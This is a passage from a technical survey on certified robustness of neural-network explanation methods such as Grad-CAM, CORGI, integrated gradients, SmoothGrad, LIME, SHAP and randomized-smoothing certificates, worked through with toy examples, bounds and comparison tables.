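|mᵢ − mⱼ| / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖_q,

as long as the input stays in the region. For a heat map of 14 × 14 cells, the size that Selvaraju and colleagues give for VGG, the gradients take 196 backward passes. This is far less work than computing the region radius itself.

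Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heat map by a guided back-propagation map to get finer detail. The guided map is constant inside the region, so all the variation there comes from the heat map.

### A certificate for class activation maps

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, the class activation map (CAM). CAM works only for networks that average each of their last feature maps over all positions and feed the averages into a single linear layer. CAM's channel weights are the weights of that layer, which are the same for every input.

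*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build a certificate called CORGI, which doesn't depend on linear regions. CORGI guarantees that the k highest cells of the map remain the k highest within an L-infinity ball, though their order may change.

For a given radius, CORGI uses an existing method, CNN-Cert, to compute lower and upper bounds for every cell of every feature map. To get the lowest possible value of a CAM cell, it multiplies positive channel weights by lower bounds and negative weights by upper bounds. Swapping the bounds gives the highest possible value. If the lowest possible value of every top-k cell is at least as high as the highest possible value of every other cell, the top-k set cannot change. CORGI then uses binary search to look for the largest radius that passes this test.

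The experiments used 48 × 48 pixel images of German traffic signs and a network with four convolutional layers and about 92% accuracy. They used the top 15 of 576 cells. For one "no entry" sign, the certified radius was 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

This radius is small mainly because small perturbations can change the maps, rather than because the bounds are loose. Gu and colleagues also attacked the maps of 100 signs from each of two classes, looking for perturbations that changed the top 15. The attack's radius was typically about five times the certified one (medians of 4.7 and 5.0, apparently after removing nine signs with ratios above 20). At that ratio, even a perfect certificate for the "no entry" sign could reach only about 0.0045, or slightly more than one brightness step per pixel.

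Requiring the same 15 cells is strict, since even a swap between the 15th and 16th counts as a failure. In a test on one image, allowing the original top cells to fall a few places lower increased the radius considerably. The certified radius and the attack's radius both grew with the gap between the kth cell and the next one, so a user can get a more stable explanation by choosing k where that gap is large.

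CORGI's certified radius can extend beyond the linear region because its bounds allow for neurons that might switch. The traffic-sign network has about 55,000 hidden neurons in its convolutional layers. If its region radius follows the rough rule of one divided by the number of neurons, it would be about 0.00002 in L2 and no larger in L-infinity. That would be about 50 times smaller than CORGI's radius for the "no entry" sign. However, CORGI took about a minute per image even for this small network and, according to its paper, does not yet scale to real applications. It also doesn't certify the label, although one can combine it with a certificate that does.

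Gu and colleagues proved a second certificate but did not test it. It divides the difference between two cells by the maximum rate at which that difference can change in the ball. They considered current estimates of this rate too loose or too slow to compute. Inside a linear region the rate is exactly ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖_q, so their formula becomes the one for Grad-CAM above.

In the table below, r is a radius within the region radius and M is the largest absolute entry of the logit's gradient. "Calculation" means the result follows directly from the method's definition.

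| Method | Behaviour in the region | What can be guaranteed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, ranking or top-k set of the logit gradient | Constant | No change | Calculation |
| Guided back-propagation from a logit | Constant | No change | Calculation |
| Gradient times input | Linear in the input | L2 change of at most Mr; a separate radius for the ranking | Calculation |
| LRP, ε-rule with negligible ε and biases included | Same as gradient times input | Same as gradient times input | Theorem of Ancona and colleagues |
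| LRP, αβ- and γ-rules | Depends on the activations | Nothing from the constant gradient alone | Calculation |
| Gradient of a probability or loss, two classes | Fixed direction, varying length | Same ranking; exact range for the length | Calculation |
| Gradient of a probability or loss, three or more classes | Direction and length vary | Bounds from the ranges of the logits | Calculation |
| Grad-CAM | Fixed channel weights, feature maps linear in the input | A bound for each cell; a separate radius for the top-k set | Calculation |
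| CAM | Same as Grad-CAM | Same as Grad-CAM, or a fixed top-k set in a ball that can cross borders | Calculation; theorem of Gu and colleagues |

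## Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP: why the guarantee does not carry over

A gradient explanation depends on the network's behaviour at a single input. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP also run the network on other inputs, such as points between a black image and the input, noisy copies, or copies with some features removed. When the explained input moves, these other inputs usually move with it, and most of them lie outside its certified ball. A constant gradient inside the ball therefore doesn't guarantee that these explanations stay the same.

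### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight path between the two and multiplies each average derivative by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide the change in output among the features.

The two-input network outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0). On the path to (1, 1), z₁ switches on at α = 1/3, z₂ at 1/2 and u₁ at 6/7. The gradient is zero until u₁ switches on and (6, 8) afterwards, so only the last seventh of the path contributes. The scores are (6/7, 8/7), which add up to the output of 2. On the path to (1, 0.9), u₁ switches on at 10/11, and the scores are (6/11, 0.9 × 8/11), or about (0.545, 0.655), which add up to 1.2. The score of x₁ is more than a third lower at (1, 0.9) than at (1, 1),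 although the plain gradient is (6, 8) at both inputs.

Throughout the certified L2 ball around (1, 1), the scores are

(1 − 6/(3x₁ + 4x₂)) × (6x₁, 8x₂).

The integrated gradients attributions range from (0, 0), where the ball touches the border of u₁, to (1.68, 2.32) on the opposite side. Although integrated gradients varies inside the ball, it is more stable than the plain gradient at that border. It shrinks smoothly to zero there, while the plain gradient jumps from (6, 8) to (0, 0).

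We can compute the integral exactly once we know where the path crosses borders between linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find these crossings layer by layer. On a straight piece of the path, a neuron's value changes at a constant rate, so its values at the two ends determine where it reaches zero. For example, z₂ goes from −2 to 2, so it crosses zero halfway. They cut the piece there and pass the shorter pieces to the next layer. The gradient is constant on each final piece, so the integral is the sum of the pieces' gradients, each weighted by the length of its piece.

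On three networks for CIFAR-10, the paths from a black image had on average about 2,600 to 14,000 pieces. Most software instead samples the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path. The usual advice is to take enough points for the scores to add up to roughly the change in output. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed this advice and found average errors of 24% to 45%. Getting the error reliably within 5% took an average of 137 to 278 points when each step used the gradient at one end, and 92 to 223 when it used the average of the gradients at both ends.

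Sampling can also add jumps that the exact integral doesn't have. With the ten points α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, the scores are (0.6, 0.8) at (1, 1) but (0, 0) at (1, 0.9), because u₁ is still off at the last sampled point.

The region certificate extends to this sampled version. Moving x by δ moves the sampled point at α by αδ. If the region radius at that point is r, the gradient there stays constant as long as δ is shorter than r/α. The average gradient is therefore certified to stay constant up to the smallest of these limits, and within that distance the scores are linear in the input, as they are for gradient times input. But with 200 points, each in its own region with a typical radius, the certified distance would be roughly a hundredth of the usual radius, which is already tiny.

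A certificate for the exact integral would have to control where the path crosses each border, the order of the crossings, and the gradients in between. The region around x covers only the end of the path. At (4, 2), for instance, all five neurons are on, the gradient is (6, 7) and the L2 region radius is 0.277. The path from (0, 0) to (4, 2) runs along the border of u₂ for 30% of its length. If x₂ is slightly above 2, u₂ is off on that stretch and the scores are about (16.8, 10.2), but if x₂ is slightly below 2, u₂ is on there and the scores are about (18, 9). The explanation therefore jumps inside the certified ball, even though the output is linear and the gradient is constant throughout the ball.

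This jump occurs only when a border passes exactly through the baseline, which is a coincidence. If a border passes close to the baseline instead, the jump becomes a very steep change.

The guarantee carries over in one case, when integrated gradients is applied to a ReLU network with no bias terms and the baseline is all zeros. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies every neuron's value by the same number, so no neuron switches on or off along the path. Integrated gradients therefore equals gradient times input, and the earlier bound for that method applies.

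### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = E[∇f(x + z)],

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. In practice, software replaces the expectation with an average over a limited number of random draws.

Suppose SmoothGrad uses only two noise offsets, +0.3 and −0.3 on x₂. At (1, 1), the noisy copies are (1, 1.3), with gradient (6, 8), and (1, 0.7), with gradient (0, 0), so SmoothGrad returns (3, 4). At (1, 1.1), both copies have gradient (6, 8), so SmoothGrad returns (6, 8). Both inputs lie in the certified L2 ball around (1, 1), where the plain gradient is constant, but the SmoothGrad explanation doubles in length between them.

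Realistic noise moves the input much further outside the ball. With σ = 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, a noisy MNIST digit is typically about 2.8 from the original in the L2 norm. That is more than 4,000 times the median region radius Lee and colleagues measured for an ordinary network, and about 90 times the median for their more strongly trained ROLL network.

If SmoothGrad reuses the same noise offsets for every input, its averaged gradient stays constant as long as the input moves less than the smallest region radius among the noisy copies. With 50 copies, that radius would be roughly a fiftieth of a typical one. If SmoothGrad draws new noise each time, it has no such guarantee, because even two runs on the same input give different explanations.

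### LIME and SHAP

LIME fits a simple model g, usually linear, to the network's outputs on altered copies a of the input. It chooses the g that minimises

average of π(x, a) (f(a) − g(a))² + Ω(g),

where π gives each copy a weight, typically larger for copies closer to x, and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

With the same two offsets as before, the outputs around (1, 1) are 4.4 and 0, so the line through them has a slope of 7.33 in x₂. Around (1, 1.1), the outputs are 5.2 and 0.4, and the slope is 8. This explanation also changes inside the certified ball, but by much less than SmoothGrad's derivative for x₂, which goes from 4 to 8. The change is smaller because a copy's output varies continuously as the copy crosses a border, while its gradient jumps.

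SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. Let f(x_S) be the output when the network receives only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is its average effect when added to a set of other features:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where d is the number of features, the sum runs over all sets S without i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S.

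A network normally needs a value for every feature, so the missing ones need replacement values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares three choices: fixed baseline values, values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features, and values drawn from the data given those features.

With zeros as the baseline, the two-input network outputs 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Each feature adds 2 if it is introduced second and nothing if it is introduced first, so the SHAP scores are (1, 1). At (1, 0.9) they are (0.6, 0.6). The two features therefore have equal SHAP scores at both points, while the gradient gives x₂ more weight.

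The copies with missing features are at least 1 away from (1, 1), which is five times the L2 region radius. One of them, (1, 0), lies on the borders of z₃ and u₂, so the effect of a small rise in x₁ depends on regions that the certificate at (1, 1) does not cover. The mismatch is worse for images. Changing one white pixel of an MNIST digit to black moves the image by 1, about 190 times the ordinary network's median L1 radius and 1,700 times its median L2 radius.

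Computing SHAP exactly for d features can require evaluating 2ᵈ sets of features. This is impossible for most images, so software samples some of the sets, and the scores then vary between runs, as LIME's do.

### How averaging can stabilise an explanation

Although the region certificate doesn't cover these methods, their explanations can be more stable than the gradient. In the loan model with the debt threshold, the derivative with respect to debt is 0 at a debt of 0.99 and −2 at 1.01. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives −0.92 and −1.08 at the same two points.

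Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that this holds in general. Let L be the largest norm of the network's gradient anywhere. If x moves by a distance r, the expected SmoothGrad explanation changes by at most

L r / σ.

This holds at every distance and requires no linear regions. The printed theorem has a constant half as large, L/(2σ), because its proof is missing a factor of 2. The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample to the printed version, since L is 1 and its smoothed derivative rises at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero.

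They prove the same bound for C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws noisy copies of the input from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad, weights them equally and fits a linear model with no penalty. Although C-LIME uses only the model's outputs and SmoothGrad averages gradients, both return the same explanation in expectation, which is the covariance between each feature and the output, divided by σ².

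For images, the result is weaker than it looks. With σ = 0.1, changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by one brightness step moves the image by 0.11. The bound then allows the explanation to change by 1.1L, which is more than the length of the longest gradient anywhere. To keep the change below 10% of L, the image can move by at most 0.01, or one step in each of six pixels. That distance is about 17 times the median region radius of the ordinary network, but the region certificate rules out any change within its radius. L is also hard to compute, and it can be much larger than the explanation at a particular input.

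The theorem also applies to the expected explanation, whereas a program prints an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. With 50 copies, the typical sampling error can be up to L/√50, or 14% of L. Moving the digit by the median region radius, 0.0006, changes the expected explanation by at most 0.6% of L, so over such short distances the sampling error can be far larger than the effect of the perturbation.

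Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of copies SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas their guarantee for C-LIME requires a number that grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, about 100 copies were enough for the two methods to agree closely, and SmoothGrad's stability levelled off at around 200. Those networks had ten neurons per hidden layer and at most 15 input features, so these numbers may be much too small for images.

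For SHAP, Lin and colleagues prove a bound that uses the same L but no noise. If a fixed baseline or values drawn regardless of the other features replace the missing ones, a move of length r changes the scores by at most

2√d L r.

A SHAP score is a weighted sum of outputs, and no output can change by more than L per unit of distance, so the change in the scores is also bounded. In the two-input network, L is about 10.8, which gives a bound of 3.0 for the step from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9), while the scores change by 0.57. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. If the replacement values depend on the features that remain, the bound also includes a term for how quickly that dependence changes, which can be large when features are closely related.

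They prove a similar bound for changes to the model. If two networks' outputs never differ by more than η, their SHAP scores differ by at most 2√d η. No such bound exists for gradients, because even a small difference between the outputs can have a steep slope.

### Stability and fidelity

SmoothGrad's expected explanation is exactly the gradient of a different function, the average of f over the noise. More noise makes this function smoother but less like the original network.

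Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study this trade-off for a different kind of stability, which is how little a map depends on the network's training data. Their upper bound on this dependence falls as σ grows, while their upper bound on the distance between the smoothed and plain maps rises in proportion to σ. Networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet gave more similar maps with SmoothGrad, but those maps could look quite different from the plain gradients. Ye and Farnia draw the same distinction as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola between debugging, which calls for less smoothing, and studying the underlying phenomenon, which calls for more.

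Their second bound cannot hold for ReLU networks when σ is small. In the loan model with debt just above 1, the true derivative is −2, but the smoothed one is close to −1 unless σ is smaller than the distance to the kink. So even very light smoothing gives the wrong slope for some inputs.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures how much fine detail a map contains by averaging its spatial frequencies. It defines the "explanation gap" as the difference in this average between the plain and smoothed maps. The gap is a rough measure, since two very different maps can contain the same amount of fine detail.

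Training a network with a smoothed version of the ReLU reduces the detail at its source, so the network's plain gradient is already less grainy. This gradient explains the network that makes the predictions, but the region certificate no longer applies, as with any smoothed activation.

### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

A recent attempt to combine stability with fidelity comes from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows the same path as integrated gradients. At each step it divides the change in output among the features using the weights

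wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where g is the gradient at that point and τ is a temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the credit to the feature with the steepest slope, and a high one spreads it evenly. In the two-input network at (1, 1), τ = 100 gives (0.86, 1.14), almost the same as integrated gradients. At τ = 3, the setting they recommend for their image networks, x₂ gets practically everything. As τ grows without limit, the scores approach (1, 1).

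Myana and colleagues bound the change in the explanation by the sum of two terms. The first reflects the change in the output along the path and does not depend on τ. The second reflects the change in the weights and is proportional to 1/τ. Both terms rely on the gradient changing at a limited rate, which it does not do at the borders of linear regions.

For ReLU networks, the theorem is applied to a copy of the network smoothed with Gaussian noise. Reducing the noise's standard deviation σ brings the copy as close to the original as one likes, but the limit on how fast the gradient changes grows in proportion to 1/σ, so the guarantee becomes useless as the copy approaches the real network. The constants in the theorem's bound are also never computed, so it isn't a certificate for any particular image. At (4, 2) in the two-input network, ERIG with τ = 100 jumps from about (12.3, 14.7) to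 (13.1, 13.9), inside the certified ball.

The experiments are more encouraging, but the size of ERIG's advantage depends on the measure. For a 101-layer residual network, the largest change found among 50 random perturbations per image averaged 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.000086 for ERIG. This measure favours methods with small scores, and ERIG can spread a single total over a whole photograph, which makes each score very small. A relative measure, which divides the change by the size of the explanation, gave 30 for integrated gradients, 102 for SmoothGrad and 1.1 for ERIG. ERIG was about 28 times as stable as integrated gradients on the relative measure, compared with 8,000 times on the first.

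To measure fidelity, they revealed pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's confidence recovered. ERIG scored 0.49, integrated gradients 0.40 and SmoothGrad 0.18, where higher is better. SmoothGrad scored below integrated gradients on all six ImageNet networks. The test depends only on the pixel ranking, so it would not penalise a map whose scores are nearly all equal.

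### Is "gradient-based" the right dividing line?

After presenting the region certificate, Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how to guarantee robustness around an input for methods that are not gradient-based. Lin and colleagues had already partly answered this question for SHAP. Their bound limits the change in the explanation to a multiple of the distance the input moves, which is one of the conditions in Noppel and Wressnegger's framework.

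The division into gradient-based and perturbation-based methods doesn't match the results very well. Integrated gradients is gradient-based, but its attributions can jump inside the certified ball. C-LIME computes no gradients, yet in expectation it equals SmoothGrad, which Noppel and Wressnegger list as both gradient-based and perturbation-based. It is more useful to look at where a method evaluates the network and whether it uses outputs or gradients there.

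| Method | Where it evaluates the network | What it uses | Largest change after a move of length r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | At the input | Slope | None inside the region; no bound from the certificate beyond it |
| Integrated gradients | Along a path | Slopes | No general bound; can jump inside the certified ball |
| SmoothGrad, in expectation | Throughout a Gaussian cloud | Slopes | Lr/σ |
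| C-LIME, in expectation | Throughout a Gaussian cloud | Outputs | Lr/σ |
| SHAP, with a fixed baseline | At copies with missing features | Outputs | 2√d Lr |

A ReLU network's outputs change at a limited rate, but its gradient jumps unless the network is linear. SHAP is easier to bound than integrated gradients because it is computed from outputs instead of gradients. SmoothGrad also uses gradients, but its Gaussian noise spreads each jump over a distance of about σ.

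The bounds in the table are loose because L covers the whole input space. Lin and colleagues suggest looking for local versions, and interval bounds on the gradient, like those of Wicker and colleagues, are one way to get them. The integrated gradients path lies in the box with the baseline x′ and the input x as opposite corners, and so do all the copies of the input that SHAP evaluates with a fixed baseline. If the derivative for feature i stays between two limits throughout this box, both methods' scores for that feature lie between those limits multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A slightly larger box also covers perturbed inputs.

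In the two-input network, the derivatives on the box from (0, 0) to (1, 1) range from 0 to 6 for x₁ and from −2 to 8 for x₂. The scores of about (0.86, 1.14) and (1, 1) fall well within these ranges, so the guarantee holds but is very loose. For an image, the box would be far larger than those Wicker and colleagues usually certified.

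## Randomized smoothing as a certificate for other explanation methods

The bounds for SmoothGrad and SHAP depend on L, the largest norm of the network's gradient at any input, which is hard to compute for a large network. Randomized smoothing, a technique originally used to certify predicted labels, gives a bound that doesn't require L or any knowledge of linear regions. It averages the explanation over random noise, and the bound holds if the explanation's scores all lie between 0 and 1.

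### How noise gives a guarantee

Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, and let p be its average over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, this overlap limits how much p can differ between them, whatever the model is.

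Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extend an earlier result for classifiers to any such function h. If the input moves by an L2 distance r, the new average lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If h is always 0 or 1, the average is simply the share of noisy copies with the value 1. This share falls fastest when the inputs with the value 1 fill one side of a flat border and the input moves straight towards the other side. The lower limit is the share in this worst case.

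In the two-input network, let h be 1 if x₂ has a larger derivative than x₁, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.1, the neuron u₁ is on in 97.7% of the noisy copies of (1, 1), where the gradient is (6, 8). In almost all the others, the gradient is (0, 0). The share p of copies where h is 1 is therefore 0.977, and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2. If the input moves a distance r, this share is still at least Φ(2 − 10r), which is above one half for r < 0.2. A majority vote on whether x₂ has the larger derivative therefore can't change within a distance of 0.2. This equals the region radius at (1, 1), although the calculation uses only the share and not the position of any border.

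In a real network we have to estimate the share from a sample. At (2, 2), x₂ keeps the larger derivative up to a distance of 1. If we draw 10,000 noisy copies and x₂ has the larger derivative in all of them, we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.32. With 100,000 copies the radius is only 0.38, while the region radius is 0.707. More noise would allow a larger radius, but the vote would depend on inputs farther away.

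The guarantee is also for a different explanation, the vote, which summarises the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. The gradient at the actual input can change while the vote stays the same. The share can change too, within the limits above, but the method works for any model we can run on noisy copies.

### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Levine and colleagues use this bound to certify the most important entries of a saliency map. Suppose entry i has a higher average score than entry j. A perturbation of length ρ could lower the first and raise the second, so the order of the two is safe if

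Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ,

where h̄ᵢ and h̄ⱼ are the two averages.

From this they derive a guaranteed overlap between the top k entries before and after the perturbation. To certify that at least 8 of the top 10 remain, it's enough to show that the entry ranked 8th stays above the one ranked 12th. Every entry ranked 8th or higher then stays above every entry ranked 12th or lower. If fewer than 8 of the original top 10 remained, at least 3 other entries would have moved into the top 10. At least one of these would have started at rank 13 or lower and moved above one of the original top 8, which the test rules out. In general, the test for an overlap of i compares the entries ranked i and 2k − i.

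The bound does not apply to ordinary SmoothGrad, so Levine and colleagues first take the absolute value of each noisy gradient and divide by its largest entry, which puts all scores between 0 and 1. The resulting certificates were vacuous. For a version that averages squared gradients, the best certificate guaranteed an overlap of only 0.023%, or about 7 of the 30,106 entries in the top fifth of an ImageNet photograph.

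Their solution, sparsified SmoothGrad, sets a fixed share of the largest gradient entries in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages over the copies. An entry's average is the share of noisy copies in which it was among the largest. A milder version that keeps some of the original scores gave a nearly vacuous certificate until it set the top 1% of entries to 1, after which it did almost as well as the sparsified version. So a few extreme entries were probably pushing all the other scores towards zero.

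Sampling adds an error to each average. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values, the error can be as large as 0.395 at 95% confidence with 50 noisy copies, the number usually suggested for SmoothGrad. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces this to 0.031. The effect can be calculated for σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the averages were exact, an entry among the largest in 90% of the noisy copies would be guaranteed to stay above any entry with an average of at most 0.84. With the sampling error from 8,192 copies, this limit drops to 0.76.

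They also prove a guarantee for single entries that doesn't require looking at the rest of the map. If each copy marks its top 10% of entries, the entries' averages across copies add up to 10% of the number of entries, so only a limited number of entries can have a high average. With the same noise, perturbation and number of copies, an entry in the top 10% in at least half of the copies is guaranteed, at the stated confidence, to stay in the top 31%.

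On 64 ImageNet photographs and a 50-layer residual network, sparsified SmoothGrad had considerably larger certificates than the unsparsified version at ρ = 0.03. This distance is enough to change 58 colour values by one brightness step each. The certificate compares the sampled map of the original photograph with the exact average for the altered one, so it does not include the sampling error that a sampled map of the altered photograph would have.

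They also attacked the maps of a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The milder version resisted the attacks much better than ordinary SmoothGrad, but no better than the version with squared gradients, for which they could certify almost nothing. For the large perturbations in this test, the certified overlap seemed far below the actual overlap.

### Uniform smoothing and an error in its proof

A guaranteed overlap ignores the sizes of the scores. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) instead aim to bound the cosine similarity between two maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They average the attribution map over all points in an L2 ball of radius r around the input.

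If the input moves by a distance of at most ε, the ball moves with it. The part that belongs to both balls contributes equally to both averages, so the averages can differ only because of the two crescents outside the overlap. Let h be the original average, M the greatest length of any attribution map, V the volume of one ball, and V_U the combined volume of the crescents. The average can then change by at most

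A = M V_U / V.

This part of the argument is correct. Wang and Kong then conclude that the cosine similarity is at least ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + A²), which would be true if the worst change were perpendicular to h. But a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. Take h = (5, 0) and A = 3, for which their formula gives 0.857. A change of (−1.8, 2.4) has length 3 and leads to (3.2, 2.4), whose cosine similarity with h is only 0.8. The correct bound is

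√(1 − A²/‖h‖²) if A < ‖h‖,

and there is no positive bound otherwise. The theorem itself fails too, and not only this step of the proof. If the attribution is some vector v in one crescent, −v in the other and zero in the overlap, the two averages point in opposite directions, while the formula promises a similarity of at least 0.45.

The correction removes the published lower bounds. Wang and Kong's formula gives a value below 0.707 only when A is greater than ‖h‖. All the bounds they report for MNIST and ImageNet at fixed perturbation sizes are below 0.707, including the bound of 0.506 for an ordinary MNIST network with r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5.

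In high dimensions, two balls overlap very little even when their centres are close. With 784 pixels, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share only about 5% of their volume. Even if the attribution were the same throughout the original ball, the corrected formula could guarantee a similarity of 0.9 only up to a distance of about 0.07.

Wang and Kong also attacked 200,000 images for each setting and found no violation of their bounds. The maps may well be as stable as they report, but this evidence covers only the attacks they tried. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, smoothing integrated gradients raised the overlap of the top features under attack from 47% to 53% for an ordinary network, but lowered it from 71% to 67% for a network trained to have stable explanations.

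### A vote on every pixel

A single number for the whole map doesn't reveal which parts of it are reliable. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify each pixel separately by treating the map like the output of a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for each of many noisy copies of the image.
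2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the others "unimportant".
3. For each pixel, count how often it received each label.
4. Certify a label if its share is above a threshold τ, with enough statistical confidence. Otherwise abstain.

Every certified pixel has the same L2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.10 at their usual settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. At that distance, the majority label's share can fall from 75% to about 50%, so the label stays the same throughout the ball. However, rerunning the procedure on the altered image may produce an abstention, because the share may have dropped below τ. Their theorem guarantees the same output, which is slightly too strong.

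A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more noisy copies. At τ = 0.95, Anani and colleagues certified no pixels, because even a unanimous vote across their 100 copies was not enough. A pixel with a true share of 95% has a 0.6% chance of getting the same label in all 100, which is more than the 0.1% error probability they allowed.

They compared twelve attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks, including a vision transformer, using three measures:

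- The certified share is the percentage of pixels that receive a label.
- Certified localisation uses a grid of four photographs from different classes. It is the share of certified important pixels that lie in the photograph of the class being explained, so random placement would give 25%.
- Faithfulness is how steeply the network's confidence falls when they delete the certified important pixels, starting with the most important.

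The certified share can be misleading when K is small. Suppose a method gave every pixel a new random score in each noisy copy. With K = 10, each pixel would be unimportant in about 90% of the copies, so with enough copies the vote would certify every pixel as unimportant. With K = 50, the vote would abstain on every pixel.

For maps computed at the input layer, RISE had the highest certified share, followed by LRP. RISE hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the network's outputs when that pixel is visible, so it already averages over thousands of altered images. The plain gradient, guided back-propagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients had certified shares of about 0%, even at the 0.10 radius.

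The gradient and guided back-propagation are both constant within a linear region, but they did this badly because noise with σ = 0.15 moves the copies of the input into other regions. The LRP maps came from a mixture of rules, most of which the constant gradient does not cover, so here smoothing certifies a method that the region certificate can't.

Maps from the last convolutional layer were more stable for all methods. The gradient and guided back-propagation had the highest certified shares there, but only because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image, and their localisation was no better than chance. Deleting the pixels in this pattern still made the network's confidence drop sharply, so these maps would have seemed good if judged only by the faithfulness test.

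Across the three measures, RISE and LRP offered the best balance. RISE also worked well on the transformer, where LRP was not tested. However, each RISE map uses 6,000 random masks, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs of the network, while LRP needs only about one forward and one backward pass per copy.

### How far one explanation remains useful

Someone who has explained one loan decision may want to know whether the same explanation works for similar applicants. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, keep the explanation fixed and ask how far away it still predicts the model's output. If f is the model and e is a simple model fitted at the original input, the fidelity at another input x is

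1 − |f(x) − e(x)|.

They look for the largest L-infinity ball in which the fidelity never falls below a threshold, usually 0.75. They do not smooth the original model and need only its outputs.

At (1, 1) in the two-input network, the local linear function is e(x) = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 12. It equals the network's output inside the linear region, so the ball's radius is at least the region's L-infinity radius, 1/7 (about 0.143). Beyond the border of u₁, the output is 0 while e becomes negative, and the error reaches 0.25 at a radius of 0.161. The ball therefore includes inputs where the network's gradient is (0, 0). A new explanation for one of those inputs would be completely different, but the one from (1, 1) still predicts the output well enough.

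Dhurandhar and colleagues saw a milder version of this on credit data with 23 features. They compared each certified LIME explanation with new ones for other applicants. On average, 85% of the top five features were the same for applicants inside the certified ball, compared with 77% for those outside it.

To find the ball, they test a box, enlarge it if they find no violation and shrink it if they do. The simplest test draws random points in the box. If violations fill a share F of the box's volume, the chance that Q points all miss them is at most e^(−QF). With 10,000 points and F = 0.1%, this is less than 1 in 20,000. With F = 0.0001%, the points miss the violations 99% of the time. Two other strategies draw more points around randomly chosen centres, and one concentrates on the centres where it has found the lowest fidelity.

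The share F is unknown, so they estimate it from the same sampled points. The stated probability is therefore also an estimate, and it can be too optimistic when no sampled point lands near a violation. In a synthetic test with ten inputs, the largest valid radius was 0.1, but one strategy returned 0.117 on average with up to 10,000 queries per box. Violations near the corners of the box are especially easy to miss. If the error grows with the sum of all 784 pixel changes, a random point in the box typically reaches only about 2% of the error at the worst corner, and the largest error among 10,000 random points is about 8% of it.

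A large ball also does not prove that an explanation is good. LIME usually had much larger balls than SHAP, but it could be less accurate at the original input. In one case LIME's fidelity there was 0.87, whereas SHAP's is typically 1. In another, LIME's fidelity there was below 0.75, so it had no ball, while SHAP did.

### Comparing the certificates

The table lists radii from the experiments above, or upper limits on those radii. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 in the first two rows, but may be scaled differently in the other L2 rows.

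| Certificate | What it guarantees | Norm | Radius | Certainty | Cost per input | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear region (Lee and colleagues) | Identical gradient | Any Lp | Median 0.0006 in L2 on MNIST, or 0.03 with ROLL at 97% accuracy | Certain | 785 passes for MNIST | Piecewise linear |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad (Levine and colleagues) | Minimum overlap of the top k entries | L2 | 0.03 on ImageNet | 95% | 8,192 gradients | Any with gradients |
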